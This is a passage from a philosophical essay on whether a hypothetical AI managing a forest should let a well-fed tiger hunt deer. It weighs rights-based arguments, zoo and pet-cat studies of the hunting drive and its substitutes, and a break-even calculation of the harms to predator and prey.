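He concludes that suspect pleasures may count, but not at anyone's expense. We first find the best option with these pleasures left out. We then reject any option that would leave someone worse off than this first option would, counting all their pleasures, including the suspect ones. Suspect pleasures can still help us choose among the options that remain.

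If we treat the thrill of killing as suspect, it could not justify letting the deer die, because the deer would be worse off. But if a robot deer that struggled and fell gave the tiger more of this thrill than a ball did, the AI would have a reason to provide the robot. Vallentyne calls his paper exploratory, and he assumes without much defence that suspect pleasures deserve some weight. Some people will reply that a racist's pleasure is worthless even when it hurts nobody. They may be right, but they probably think so because the pleasure reflects badly on the racist, which isn't true of a tiger enjoying a robot deer.

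### What a rule would have to exclude

Anyone who wants to exclude a predator's interest in hunting needs a rule that still counts its interest in food. A rule against malice would not exclude either interest, and a rule against every interest whose satisfaction harms another animal would exclude too much. When grass is scarce, one deer's meal may leave another hungry, yet the first deer's interest in eating surely counts for something.

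Rawls's wording suggests that we should ignore an interest only if satisfying it *requires* a victim. In our forest the AI has other meat, so the tiger's interest in food counts. But if the meat ran out, that interest would stop counting, although nothing about the tiger had changed. That seems wrong. Even if we decided that a starving tiger couldn't have the deer, its hunger would matter as much as before.

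We could instead look at what the tiger wants, and ignore an interest only if another animal's death is part of what would satisfy it, not just a means of satisfying it. Meat satisfies hunger wherever it comes from, so the tiger's interest in food would count even when the only meat available was a deer. Its interest in stalking and chasing would count too, and we would ignore only an interest in the kill itself.

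This is the most defensible of these rules, but it excludes much less than the whole interest in hunting and might exclude nothing. Perhaps the tiger wants to seize something warm that struggles and then goes still. If a machine could give it that, no animal's death would be part of what it wants. The rule would make a difference only if nothing but a living victim would satisfy the tiger.

Even then, the rule covers only what the tiger wants, not how it feels. Suppose only living deer will satisfy a particular tiger, and it is miserable without them. Its desire for a deer's death gives it no claim under this rule, but it also has an interest in not being miserable. That interest doesn't require anyone to die, because the AI may be able to relieve the misery in some other way. Similarly, once we have locked up Cowen's insane attacker, his misery gives him a claim on us, but his wish for victims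 doesn't.

### Whether a tiger can wrong a deer

Regan believed that animals have rights, but he denied that a predator violates them. In *The Case for Animal Rights*, he argued that only a moral agent, someone who can be held responsible for what they do, can violate a right. A wolf is not a moral agent, so a sheep that it kills suffers no injustice, and justice doesn't require us to protect the sheep. Regan wanted to show that animal rights don't commit us to policing nature. But if he is right, a predator's hunting doesn't require an injustice, so Rawls's rule gives us no reason to ignore the predator's interest in it.

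In *Predation*, Sapontzis (1984) thinks we should judge an act separately from whoever does it. A small child who torments a cat is innocent, but his parents should stop him, and for the same reason they should stop the cat from killing birds. Sapontzis would extend this obligation to wild predators whenever stopping them would prevent more suffering than it caused. David Benatar, discussing an argument by Peter Alward, calls killing that someone ought to stop "prevent-worthy", as distinct from blameworthy. A tiger's kill might be prevent-worthy even though the tiger is not to blame.

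Dale Jamieson objects to Regan with a case in which a boulder is rolling down a mountain towards a man, and you can save him by shouting a warning. In one version, a woman deliberately pushed the boulder at him. In others, she dislodged it by stepping or sneezing, a wolf dislodged it while stalking its prey, or a landslide set it moving. Regan's theory seems to imply that justice requires you to shout if the woman attacked the man, but not if the wolf or the landslide moved the boulder, even though he needs the warning just as much in every case.

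Regan replied that he had never denied that we have duties to help people who are not victims of injustice, though he admitted that he should have said more about these duties. He would warn the man about any of the boulders. He still saw no duty to protect the sheep, because he thought wild animals were competent to look after themselves. His reply makes it harder to apply Rawls's rule to the tiger. If the AI should save the deer out of kindness rather than justice, letting the tiger hunt would be unkind but not unjust.

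Ebert and Machan (2012), in *Innocent Threats and the Moral Problem of Carnivorous Animals*, find a worse problem for Regan. They argue that, in some cases where an innocent person endangers somebody else, his theory gives us a duty *not* to help the person in danger, the opposite of what he believed. A theory can avoid this result by accepting that beings who are not moral agents can violate rights. But then the tiger violates the deer's rights, and Rawls's rule would exclude the tiger's interest in killing.

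Ebert and Machan avoid a general duty to rescue deer by adopting a libertarian view, under which justice doesn't normally require us to help someone whose rights are under attack. A child's parents or society may have a special duty to save the child from a lion, and an owner may have one to save a pet wildebeest, but nobody has such a duty to a wild wildebeest. Josh Milburn objects that this view would allow a passer-by to watch a lion maul a stranger's child, even if the passer-by could stop the attack with very little effort or risk.

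### Who is responsible for the encounter

In *Rabbits, stoats and the predator problem*, Milburn (2015) agrees with Regan that only moral agents violate rights, but he asks whether a moral agent is responsible for the predator's attack. When a wolf kills a deer in remote woodland, nobody wrongs the deer, just as nobody would if a tree fell on it. But a zookeeper who puts a deer in a wolf's enclosure violates the deer's rights. The owners of a pet cat are partly responsible for the mice it kills, because the cat belongs to human society and hunts successfully thanks to what people do.

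The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane describes a case that is difficult for this approach. A toddler has found a knife and, without realising what he is doing, is about to cut his sleeping father's throat. His mother is watching and obviously ought to stop him. Milburn replies that somebody must have let the child get hold of the knife, and that this person is responsible for the threat to the father. But if the knife had washed up on a beach through nobody's fault, the mother would have just as much reason to take it away. Milburn could agree, since he leaves open whether we have duties to help that don't depend on rights, but he would have to add that the father's rights were not the reason.

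His main example is Rabbit Isle, an imaginary island where stoats hunt rabbits. It used to be the end of a peninsula, and both species were already there when the sea cut it off, so no one wrongs the rabbits by leaving the stoats alone. If people had brought the stoats to the island to kill the rabbits, they would be responsible for the deaths, and the rabbits would have a claim to protection. But intentions and history both matter, so if the locals rescued stoats from a sadist who had captured them on the peninsula, they might release them on the island without violating the rabbits' rights.

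At first the AI's forest resembles Rabbit Isle, because the AI found the tiger and the deer already living there and did not arrange the kills it could prevent. But the AI now feeds the tiger and controls the number of deer. A tiger that eats the AI's meat and still hunts is rather like a pet cat, because its keeper's food gives it some of its strength. If the AI also moved deer into the tiger's range, its role would be close to the zookeeper's. By Milburn's reasoning, the deer's claim to protection grows stronger as the AI runs more of the forest. If the AI is not a moral agent, that claim would be against the people who built it and put it in charge. An AI that only watched the forest would have much less responsibility.

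So letting the tiger kill might be unjust because of what the AI has done, not what the tiger does. Rawls's rule would then count against the tiger's interest in hunting. But the AI would also have more responsibility for the tiger. Abbate (2015) argues that killing an animal attacker is morally problematic when human actions created the conflict. The same reasoning makes it harder to ignore a tiger's frustration when an AI has decided where the tiger lives and what it may chase.

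Milburn sees a reason to hesitate before stopping a wolf from catching a goat, because doing so might violate the wolf's rights, whereas shouting about a boulder interferes with nobody. Elsewhere he suggests feeding the stoats on shellfish or other animals that may not be sentient, and treats this as a solution that violates no one's rights. That would be true if the stoats then left the rabbits alone. If they kept hunting, someone would have to restrain them, which might violate their rights, as with the wolf.

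### Stopping an innocent threat

An innocent threat is someone who endangers another person through no fault of their own, such as a man whom the wind blows off a cliff towards a woman below. Many people think she may protect herself, even if this does him some harm. The tiger is similarly innocent when it attacks the deer, and the AI may be justified in stopping it on the deer's behalf. But it doesn't follow that the tiger's loss counts for nothing.

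The usual limits on self-defence suggest that the predator's interest does count. The woman may not kill the falling man if she can save herself by stepping aside, or if he would only bruise her. These limits make sense only if it matters what happens to him. Likewise, the AI shouldn't shoot the tiger if a loud noise would drive it away. If the tiger's losses counted for nothing, the AI would have no reason to choose the noise.

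Alward compares a lion to an innocent person who will be shot unless she kills somebody else. He thinks the lion's position is different because it has to keep killing. That strengthens the case for stopping it, but its life doesn't become less valuable with each victim. The AI's tiger will eat whether or not it kills, so it has less to lose than Alward's lion, though it may still have something to lose.

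A defender of the no-claim view could accept all this and say that we should care about the tiger's life and feelings, but not about its wish to kill. The toddler with the knife may be enjoying himself, and his mother should take the knife away gently and comfort him when he cries, but his enjoyment is no reason at all to let him keep it.

That seems right, but it doesn't show that his delight has no value. Another possible explanation is that the father has a right not to have his throat cut, however much anyone would enjoy it. To test whether the enjoyment itself counts, we need a case in which nobody would be worse off.

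Suppose a deer falls from a cliff near the tiger and lies permanently unconscious, and the AI can't save it. If an interest in killing has no value, the AI has no reason to prefer letting the tiger kill the deer over delivering the tiger's usual meat. But most of us would probably let the tiger kill the deer, and would think this a small piece of luck for the tiger. We would refuse a sadist who wanted to kill a dying stranger, even if the stranger felt nothing, because the sadist's desire is vile, but we don't feel that way about the tiger's desire.

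Someone could still agree with Vallentyne that the tiger's interest in killing counts when the deer has nothing left to lose but never counts against a healthy deer. The tiger would then have no claim to any deer that could still live, but the AI would have a reason to give the tiger the most satisfying lure available.

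## Evidence on whether predators suffer when they cannot hunt, and whether substitutes help

We need evidence to judge how badly a tiger would miss hunting and how far a lure could make up for it. The ideal study would follow wild tigers that had plenty of meat but could never catch a deer. Existing studies cover pet cats, laboratory animals and zoo carnivores instead. Zoo carnivores, like the menagerie animals Salt described, have lost much more than the chance to hunt.

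### Hunting on a full stomach

In 1976 the psychologist Robert Adamec tested whether cats would leave good food to attack prey. He kept six cats without food for 48 hours and found which of six foods, including salmon and freshly killed rat, they preferred. Later he let each hungry cat eat for 45 seconds before bringing in a live rat. Every cat stopped eating, crossed about four feet and attacked the rat, according to Adamec's abstract, which the blog post *cats prefer killing thant eating* (2013) reprints. WikiVet's *Feline Predatory Behaviour* adds that the cats moved the dead rat close to the food and resumed eating.

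The experiment shows that prey can draw a cat away from its food, but not that a cat that has eaten its fill still wants to hunt. These cats were very hungry, and it makes sense for a hungry animal to leave a piece of salmon to seize a rat that may escape, since the salmon will still be there afterward.

Evidence from pet cats suggests that many predators hunt even when they are not hungry. The review *Uncontrolled Outdoor Access for Cats* describes a study in a suburb in the south-eastern United States, where researchers fitted cameras to pet cats that could roam outdoors. Their owners were presumably feeding them, yet 44 per cent of the cats preyed on wild animals. Most of the successful hunters caught one or two animals in seven days, and some caught as many as five. The charity International Cat Care gives an evolutionary explanation. Fewer than half of a cat's attempts succeed, so a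 cat that waited until it was hungry to hunt would run a high risk of starving.

Hunger seems to affect the kill more than the chase. International Cat Care says that hungry cats are far more likely to kill and eat what they catch, and WikiVet says that they kill faster, while well-fed cats toy with their prey for longer. If tigers are similar, a tiger that the AI feeds will mostly keep its interest in stalking and catching, which a lure might satisfy. A well-fed tiger might also take longer to kill the deer, which is another reason not to let the tiger have it.

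Cats don't seem to want to work for their food. Many animals will work for food even when the same food is freely available, which psychologists call contrafreeloading. Mikel Delgado and colleagues (2021) offered 17 indoor cats a choice between a food puzzle and an open tray, and the cats ate more from the tray. Only four showed even a weak tendency to contrafreeload. A cat that ignores a puzzle may still leap at a mouse, so it is probably driven to pursue things that behave like prey. If so, hiding a tiger's meat would be a poor substitute for letting it chase something.

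Experiments on mice suggest that the target of a hunt need not be alive. In *Integrated Control of Predatory Hunting by the Central Nucleus of the Amygdala*, Wenfei Han, Ivan de Araujo and colleagues (2017) used light to switch on nerve cells in the central amygdala, a region deep in the brain. The mice then attacked both insects and artificial prey. One pathway from this region controlled pursuit, and another controlled the neck and jaw muscles used for the killing bite. Damaging either pathway disrupted only the behavior it controlled.

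This supports the idea that chasing and killing are distinct activities, and that an animal could chase without killing. But the researchers activated the circuit artificially. A mouse that attacks an artificial insect under these conditions may not find the attack satisfying, and a wild tiger without such stimulation may quickly learn to tell a lure from a deer.

### Wanting and liking

An animal may feel driven to do something without enjoying it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that electrically stimulating part of a rat's brain made it eat more without appearing to enjoy the food more. They also destroyed nearly all the dopamine in other parts of rats' brains. Those rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without help, but when the experimenters put sugar in their mouths, they still made the facial movements that rats make when something tastes good.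 Berridge calls the drive "wanting" and the pleasure "liking".

Adamec's cats wanted the rat, but we can't tell whether they liked catching it. This matters because, if hunting is mainly a drive and not a pleasure, an AI that could prevent the drive from arising would do a tiger little harm.

Whether a predator suffers when it cannot hunt depends on what sets off the drive. Hunger builds up by itself, but fear usually needs something to be afraid of. Adamec's cats attacked a rat that was in front of them, so his experiment doesn't show whether they would have missed rats if they had never seen one. If the drive needs a prompt, a tiger on an island without prey might be comfortable. The AI's tiger would be worse off because it shares a forest with deer. Every day it would see and smell them, and the AI would have to stop it from hunting. Moving the deer out of range might spare the tiger much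 of this frustration, though it would make the forest more like a zoo.

Failing to catch something is not in itself distressing. *A Comparison of Food and Non-Food Enrichment with Zoo-Housed African Lions* (2025) notes that wild lions succeed in only about 40 per cent of their hunts, and that an animal may want to explore and search whether or not it finds food. So a lure that usually got away would not be cruel. A predator would be frustrated if it never got the chance to try, or perhaps if it never succeeded.

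A good way to measure how much an animal minds being without something is to test how hard it will work for access and how stressed it gets when access is blocked. In 2001 Georgia Mason and colleagues made farmed mink push open weighted doors to reach various things, including toys, a tunnel and a second nest. The mink pushed hardest for a pool they could swim in. When the researchers shut the mink out of the pool for a day, the animals' stress hormones rose about as much as when they went without food. To test hunting the same way, researchers could put a lure behind a heavy door, measure how hard a well-fed tiger pushed to reach it, then lock the door and measure the tiger's stress hormones. Most research on big cats relies instead on how much they pace.

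### Why carnivores pace

Stereotypy is repetitive behaviour with no apparent goal, and in captive carnivores it usually means pacing the same route again and again. Mellor and Mason (2023), in *Feeding, mating and animal wellbeing*, say that such behaviour may reflect frustration, repeated attempts to cope, or neurological impairment. For a long time the most popular explanation of pacing was that the animal had a drive to hunt and nothing to hunt. Carnivores pace most just before feeding time, and often pace less when keepers make their food harder to get. Enrichment means objects and activities that give zoo animals more to do. The review *Can Zoos Ever Be Big Enough for Large Wild Animals* reports that 79 per cent of enrichment studies on land carnivores concerned food or artificial prey.

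But an animal that paces before a meal may be waiting for its keeper. In 2003 Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason tested whether frustrated hunting causes stereotypy, using data on 33 species of Carnivora, the order of mammals that includes cats, dogs and bears. If it does, species that depend more on hunting in the wild should show more stereotypy in captivity. Clubb and Mason found no such pattern. Stereotypy was worst in species that travel a long way each day, and in large species with large home ranges, such as the polar bear. Wide-ranging species also lost more of their young in captivity.

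This result is evidence against the usual explanation of pacing, but it doesn't show that predators are content without prey. A comparison between species can detect only harms that vary between them. If the loss of hunting made every predator equally miserable, how often a species hunts would not predict how much it paces.

*Stereotypic route-tracing in captive Carnivora is predicted by species-typical home range sizes* (Kroshko, Clubb and colleagues, 2016) repeated the analysis with more data and stricter rules. The database covered over 1,300 animals, about 450 of which showed stereotypies, and the main analysis used only the 23 species with at least five animals showing them. The study partly addresses the worry about comparing predators with one another, because a few members of the Carnivora, such as the giant panda, live mostly on plants. A species' position in the food chain did not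 predict how much it paced, but so few of these species eat mostly plants that the test may easily have missed a difference.

Large home ranges again predicted more pacing. Species that chase their prey over long distances, such as cheetahs and coyotes, also seemed more prone to severe pacing, and this effect appeared to be separate from that of home range. Kroshko and colleagues conclude that some carnivores can't readily give up pursuit even when keepers meet their physical needs. Pursuit might be what animal-welfare scientists call a behavioural need, an activity that an animal has an inborn tendency to carry out even when it no longer serves its original purpose.

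The finding about chases is fragile. It rests on about five species, and Kroshko and colleagues tested seven measures of foraging. If none of these measures were related to pacing and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in twelve chance of getting at least one result this strong. How often a species hunts, how often it kills and how far it travels between kills did not predict pacing, although there were few data on these either. Even if the finding is right, it gives more reason to worry about cheetahs than about tigers, which creep close to their prey and rush at it.

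Kroshko and colleagues also wanted to compare wild-caught animals with those born in captivity, but they dropped the comparison because they knew the origin of only about 15 per cent of the animals. Animals that remember life in the wild should suffer most if pacing comes from frustration, while animals born in zoos should be worse off if it comes from a confined upbringing that harms the developing brain. The comparison would have been especially useful here because the AI's tiger grew up in the wild and has spent its life hunting.

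Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023), in *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles*, asked why a large range makes captivity so hard. They used data on 456 pacing animals from 27 species. For each species, they divided the distance the animal travels in a day by the circumference of its annual home range, treated as a circle. The ratio is 1.17 for the red fox, because it travels further in a day than the circumference of its range, and 0.04 for the giant panda, because it uses a small patch for a while and then moves to another.

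Species with low scores paced much more. The score accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in pacing, or 44 per cent without the polar bear, an extreme case. Home range size accounted for only 18 per cent. Young animals of low-scoring species were also more likely to die in zoos. Bandeli and colleagues suggest that these animals may need novelty, mental challenge or control over where they live. Their pacing may be a frustrated attempt to leave for somewhere new.

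They also say that opportunities to hunt will not solve the underlying problem, but their data don't quite establish this. They considered the share of its diet that each species hunts, but dropped this measure because it was unrelated to home range, without checking whether it predicted pacing. They did not retest chase distance either. They also cite research in which feeding enrichment reduced pacing by about half on average. They regard this as a limited success, but it suggests that such enrichment helps the animal, even if only by relieving boredom.

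The best-supported cause of pacing therefore doesn't apply to our tiger, because it keeps its range, chooses where to sleep and can move between valleys. But it might suffer even if it doesn't pace. Kroshko and colleagues note that some animals become inactive under stress instead.

*Can Zoos Ever Be Big Enough for Large Wild Animals* describes an expert panel that ranked foraging first among the psychological priorities of adult Amur tigers, with walking, exploring and maintaining a territory also high on the list. The review treats this as support for Clubb and Mason, but the ranking seems to fit the older explanation at least as well. It is weak evidence for either, because it records what experts believe, and experts who have spent years using food to enrich tigers' lives might be expected to put foraging first. Foraging also includes more than killing, so a tiger that searched for a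 lure and then ate the AI's meat would still be doing much of it.

### Live fish and horse bones

In *To hunt or not to hunt*, Bashaw, Bloomsmith and colleagues (2003) gave horse leg bones and live fish to five African lions and Sumatran tigers. On days when the tigers got fish, their stereotypy fell from 60 per cent of observations to 30 per cent, and it stayed lower for two more days. The bones also reduced stereotypy in both species.

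If fish can suffer, however, giving live fish to a tiger only moves the harm from deer to fish. The bones are a more encouraging sign that predators could do without live prey. Bones don't flee or struggle, so at least some of the benefit must have come from something other than a hunt. Perhaps the cats enjoyed gnawing, or liked having something new.

Horse bones and the whole carcasses that many zoos now use still come from dead animals. A zoo can spare an animal the terror of the chase by killing it first, but the animal still dies to feed or entertain the cat. These studies are useful to an AI only if it can make an artificial carcass, with hide and bone for a tiger to tear apart as well as meat.

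### Whole carcasses

Enemark, Clauss and colleagues (2023), in *The behavioural effects of feeding lean meat vs whole rabbit carcasses*, studied three captive-born jaguars, two females and a male, at Parken Zoo in Sweden. The jaguars were fed lean beef on ten days and the same weight of whole dead rabbit on another ten. They spent an average of 17 minutes eating the rabbit and 5 minutes eating the beef, but with either food they paced for about 11 minutes in the two hours after feeding. The extra feeding time was less than one per cent of the day, so a rabbit may have been too small to make a difference.

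In *Feasts and fasts*, Brunner, Burkevica and colleagues (2026) then compared four diets in the same jaguars over eight weeks: plucked chickens, chickens with feathers, beef on the bone, and whole sheep or goats, with days of fasting in between. Keepers hung the sheep and goats from a beam about two metres up, so the jaguars had to pull them down. On feeding days the jaguars spent 12 minutes on plucked chicken and 88 minutes on a large carcass. They carried and guarded the carcasses, and came back to feed the next day. Even so, the diet had no substantial effect on stereotypic pacing.

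These jaguars paced for only about 15 minutes a day, so there was little pacing to reduce. Bashaw's tigers had spent most of their observed time in stereotypy before they got the fish. A substitute may help an animal that is coping badly but make little visible difference to one that is coping fairly well.

*Using longitudinal data to evaluate the behavioural impact of a switch* (Finch, Williams and Holmes, 2020) describes a nine-year-old lioness at Chester Zoo in England who was coping badly and spent about 21 per cent of the observed time pacing. Her keepers replaced her daily joints of meat with calf carcasses, some smaller meals and days without food. Her pacing didn't fall significantly in the first weeks, but a year later it was down to 0.1 per cent. Finch and colleagues think she needed time to get used to the new routine.

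This is the largest improvement in any of the carcass studies described here, but it concerns one animal. The zoo chose her because her pacing had increased, and it might have decreased again without any treatment. There was also no similar lioness on the old diet for comparison. Finch and colleagues report no major changes in her management during the periods when they collected data, but something else could have affected her behavior over the year.

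*Effects of implementing a whole-carcass feeding routine on the behaviour* (Hryhorenko, Demoulin and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result in three male African lions at Monarto Safari Park in South Australia. After four weeks on their usual diet, the lions received about 200 kilograms of whole kangaroo and goat every nine days for eight weeks, and had up to three days to eat it. Pacing rose from 1.8 per cent of observations to 2.8 per cent in the first month and 3.8 per cent in the second, although the researchers had expected it to fall.

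The lions may have got worse because their schedule changed, rather than because they were fed carcasses. On the new diet, they could no longer take part in public feeding, so keepers also changed when they moved them between enclosures. The lions paced most around the times when keepers usually arrived or moved them. A second group stayed on the ordinary diet, but it had behaved so differently from the start that the researchers did not use it to judge the new feeding routine. The evidence is therefore one lioness who improved and three lions who got slightly worse, in different zoos and under different routines.

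None of these animals got to chase anything, either. A carcass lets a cat tear, carry, guard and eat, as it would after a kill. If hunting matters to a tiger because of the stalk and the pursuit, we shouldn't expect a dead goat to satisfy it. The disappointing results with carcasses are therefore weak evidence that a good lure would fail.

### Food that resists

Finch and colleagues mention an earlier study in which both Bengal tigers and cougars paced significantly less when keepers hung a carcass on a bungee cord. The cord pulls against the cat, as struggling prey would. This is perhaps the closest the zoo research comes to the struggle at the end of a hunt, though it leaves out the stalking and the chase.

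A feeding pole is a tall post with meat at the top, which a big cat has to climb or jump for. According to *A Comparison of Food and Non-Food Enrichment with Zoo-Housed African Lions*, tigers that use them have lower rates of joint disease and less body fat. Those benefits are a good reason to install one, but they don't show that a tiger is less frustrated, because it could get excellent exercise from the pole and still want to hunt.

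The same paper reports an experiment with twelve lions at Orana Wildlife Park in New Zealand, using data from 2010 and 2011. On some mornings the lions found new food, such as ice blocks, gelatine or eggs. On others they found lavender, clean sheets or mirrors. They explored more and rested less with either kind of item than on ordinary days. Stereotypy differed slightly between conditions in an overall test, but no two conditions differed clearly from each other. The non-food items therefore had much the same general effect as the food, at least for an hour. A need for novelty explains this more easily than a need for prey does, which fits Bandeli's findings.

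More activity may not mean better welfare. The New Zealand researchers were pleased that their lions rested less. Finch and colleagues were pleased that their lioness rested more, up from 43 to 65 per cent of the time, because wild lions rest a great deal after a large meal. Both may be right, but rest can also be a sign that an animal has given up. Hryhorenko and colleagues warn that a change in behaviour doesn't by itself show that an animal is better off. The New Zealand researchers also cite the philosopher Heather Browning, who argues that natural behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for good welfare, and that we should look at what animals prefer and enjoy.

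A predator's preferences would be a better guide to choosing lures than similarity to a wild hunt. Suppose the AI let a tiger choose each evening between a realistic mechanical deer and a tub of cold water. If the tiger always chose the water, that would suggest it prefers the water to the deer, and the AI could stop trying to make the deer run more realistically.

### Play and better food for pet cats

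A pet cat's life is closer than a zoo cat's to the one the AI's tiger would have. People feed pet cats, and many of the cats roam freely within reach of living animals. In *Provision of High Meat Content Food and Object Play Reduce Predation*, Cecchetti, Crowley and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of making them hunt less. Their twelve-week trial in south-west England included 355 cats in 219 households, each with at least one cat that regularly brought home prey. Owners recorded what the cats brought home before and during the treatment, and a control group changed nothing.

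In one group, owners played with their cats for five to ten minutes a day, using a toy on a fishing rod and a toy mouse. These cats brought home 25 per cent fewer animals than expected from the control group's trend. The number of mammals fell by 35 per cent, but the number of birds didn't change noticeably. In another group, owners switched their cats to a grain-free food high in meat, and total prey fell by 36 per cent. A third group got its usual dry food in a puzzle feeder and brought home 33 per cent more animals. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that these cats may have had trouble getting at the food and become hungry or frustrated.

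The effect of play is the best evidence so far that a substitute can replace some hunting. The cats played with a toy for only a few minutes, and they might hunt even less if they could chase a realistic lure for an hour. But they still brought home most of the prey they would otherwise have caught, so an AI that relied on play alone would have to keep restraining the tiger. And if the cats hunted less because they were tired, play may not have satisfied them at all.

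The effect of food is a reason to doubt that fed cats hunt only for the sake of hunting. Cecchetti and colleagues think ordinary cat food may lack some nutrient that cats then look for in prey, though they couldn't identify it. If so, some of pet cats' apparent interest in hunting is an unmet interest in food. An AI should get the tiger's diet right before it concludes that the tiger has an unsatisfied need to kill. The food in this trial was made from animals, so it spared mice and birds but required killing livestock. If a single nutrient explains the effect, people could add it to the cats' food without using more meat.

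The trial measured the prey that cats brought home, which in the American camera study was only 23 per cent of the animals they caught. Play could in principle have changed what the cats carried home rather than what they caught. The evidence on play is also mixed. *What the Cat Dragged in*, a British study of the prey that pet cats bring home, notes that one study linked play with more predation, and suggests that toys may satisfy some cats while giving others useful practice. A lifelike lure might likewise give a tiger practice, making it more dangerous to the deer if the AI ever failed to guard them.

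The main limitation of the study by Cecchetti and colleagues is that it counted dead animals and did not measure the cats' happiness. A cat that plays more and hunts less may be more satisfied, or it may only be distracted. Of the 38 owners in the play group who answered a survey, 29 planned to keep playing with their cats, and most cats joined in readily. This suggests that the cats liked the toys, but it doesn't show whether a cat with a toy and no mice to hunt would miss hunting.

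### What Nussbaum's claim about cats gains and loses

Nussbaum said that we should assume a substitute will do unless there is overwhelming evidence that cats are miserable when they can't kill birds. These studies provide no such evidence, largely because the researchers were studying other things. Cecchetti's cats could all go on hunting, so the trial couldn't show what happens to a cat that has toys and no prey. Millions of cats live entirely indoors, and researchers could compare those that have good toys with those that don't, or with cats that hunt. Until they do, Nussbaum's claim depends more on where she places the burden of proof than on what we know about cats.

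Play reduces hunting, well-fed cats are less inclined to kill what they catch, and the brains of mice seem to control the chase and the bite separately. These findings suggest that something other than living prey can satisfy part of the drive to hunt, as Nussbaum's general description of it requires. But the results with puzzle feeders suggest that a substitute that leaves out the chase and only makes eating harder may do nothing for the drive, and may even make the cat hunt more.

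Her claims about big cats are less well supported. She wrote that a lion unable to use its predatory powers appears to suffer greatly, and she took the Bronx Zoo's tiger to be satisfied with its ball. We now have reason to think that a captive lion's visible distress comes largely from being unable to roam, in which case neither a ball nor a gazelle would do much about the cause. This weakens her case that we owe predators an outlet, because she made the outlet's value depend on frustration causing considerable pain. A tiger that could not hunt but still lived in its forest might feel much less of that pain than the caged animals she had in mind. But it would also see deer every day that it could not catch, which almost no zoo tiger does, and we cannot tell from these studies how well it would bear that.

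## How much the harm to predators weighs: a worked comparison

Nobody knows how badly a fed tiger would suffer among deer it could never catch, but we can calculate how badly it would have to suffer before an AI that simply adds up harms should let it hunt. We can then check whether the answer changes if the AI follows some other rule.

### A break-even sum

Suppose the tiger has plenty of meat. Let H be the harm it would suffer in a year of full frustration, with no hunting and no substitute. Let r be the share of that harm that remains when the AI provides the best lure it can build, so that the residual harm is r × H. Let N be the number of animals the tiger would kill in a year if the AI left it alone. Finally, let D be the harm that each kill does to the prey beyond the harm of the death it would otherwise die. D includes the life the animal loses as well as any extra fear and pain.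 An AI that adds up harms should allow the hunting only if

r × H > N × D

If H = 100, r = 0.3 and N = 50, the residual harm is 30, and dividing it by 50 kills gives a break-even value of 0.6 for D. If each kill does more harm than that, the AI should stop the tiger. If the lure is useless, r is 1 and the break-even value rises to 2.

These values of H and r are illustrative. We set H to 100 only to have a unit, and we can't determine r from the studies of zoo carnivores and pet cats. If a year of full frustration is 100 units, a day is about 0.27, so 0.6 is roughly two days of full frustration and 2 is about a week. With a fairly good lure, the AI should allow the hunting only if being killed by a tiger is less bad for a deer than two days of full frustration are for a tiger. We also don't know how a deer's welfare compares with a tiger's, so we would have to multiply D throughout by a factor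 for that difference.

Someone who thinks a wish to kill gives the tiger no claim can leave that wish out of H, but still has to include the tiger's misery.

### How many animals a tiger kills

N is the easiest number to find. Miller, Hebblewhite and colleagues (2013), in *Estimating Amur tiger (Panthera tigris altaica) kill rates and potential consumption rates*, tracked three adult tigers in the Russian Far East with satellite collars for 830 days in all. They searched places where a tiger had lingered and found 111 kills, mostly deer and wild boar. These imply 48.8 kills a year for each tiger, which they raised to 55.8, or one every six and a half days, to account for kills at places they hadn't searched. They give a range of 50 to 61, but the uncertainty is probably wider because they tracked only three tigers.

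Earlier field studies in Russia and Nepal produced figures from 36 to 100. Another approach is to calculate how much a tiger must eat. *Amur tiger (Panthera tigris altaica) energetic requirements* puts the minimum at 18.2 prey a year for a female without cubs, 24.8 for a male, and 53.8 for a female raising four cubs. Wild tigers ate more than this method predicted.

| Kills a year | Break-even D if r = 0.3 | Break-even D if r = 1 |
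|---|---|---|
| 18.2 (minimum for a female without cubs) | 1.65 | 5.49 |
| 36 (lowest earlier field estimate) | 0.83 | 2.78 |
| 55.8 (Miller and colleagues) | 0.54 | 1.79 |
| 100 (highest earlier field estimate) | 0.30 | 1.00 |

All these tigers were hunting for food. If the AI let our tiger hunt but kept feeding it, the tiger would probably kill fewer animals. Suppose it killed ten a year and was fully satisfied. With the lure as the alternative, the break-even value would rise to 3, which is about eleven days of full frustration for each deer.

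This suggests a compromise between allowing all hunting and allowing none. The first few kills of the year might relieve most of the tiger's frustration, and the fiftieth hardly any. An AI that adds up harms should therefore consider how much frustration each further kill would relieve. If one hunt a year removed the whole residual harm of 30, the AI should allow that hunt unless it did the deer more harm than 110 days of full frustration would do the tiger. It's hard to believe that a single hunt would relieve so much, and a successful one might even make the tiger more frustrated afterwards. Still, even if stopping all fifty hunts would do less harm than allowing them all, allowing a few might do less harm than either.

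### What a kill costs the deer

D is much harder to estimate than N. Bramble divides the harms of predation into the anxiety of being hunted, the pain of the attack, and the pleasures the victim would have had if it had lived. From these we must subtract whatever the animal would have suffered in a later death. *Why Preventing Predation Can Be a Morally Right Cause for Effective Altruism* (Neira 2023) lists hunger, disease, parasites and extreme weather among the other harms wild animals face. Our AI has ruled out hunger, but a deer it saves from the tiger may still die slowly of an infection.

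Even so, D looks large if the deer's lost life counts. Suppose a tiger's kill and the later death would be equally painful, and the deer would otherwise have had one more fairly good year. D is then the value of that year to the deer, and the hunt is justified only if the year matters less than two days of frustration for a tiger. Many victims have more than a year to lose, since about half of the large hoofed animals that Miller's tigers killed were juveniles. The many-meals argument is therefore very strong when we add up harms.

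An AI that counted all the welfare in the forest might reach a different result. The forest can feed only so many deer, so for each deer that lives longer, the AI may have to prevent a birth. The first deer's extra years would then replace years another deer might have had, and the total might hardly change. There would still be fewer deaths, but the case for stopping the tiger would now rest mostly on the pain and fear of being killed. It isn't obvious that a quarter of an hour of terror is worse than two days of a tiger's frustration. The AI therefore has to decide whether it is protecting particular deer or trying to produce the most deer welfare.

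### Adding the fear of failed hunts

The tiger also frightens animals that get away. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *Siberian Tiger*, tigers succeed in only about 10 per cent of their hunts, which implies nine failures for every kill. If each failed hunt causes an amount of fear F, hunting wins only if

r × H > N × (D + 9F)

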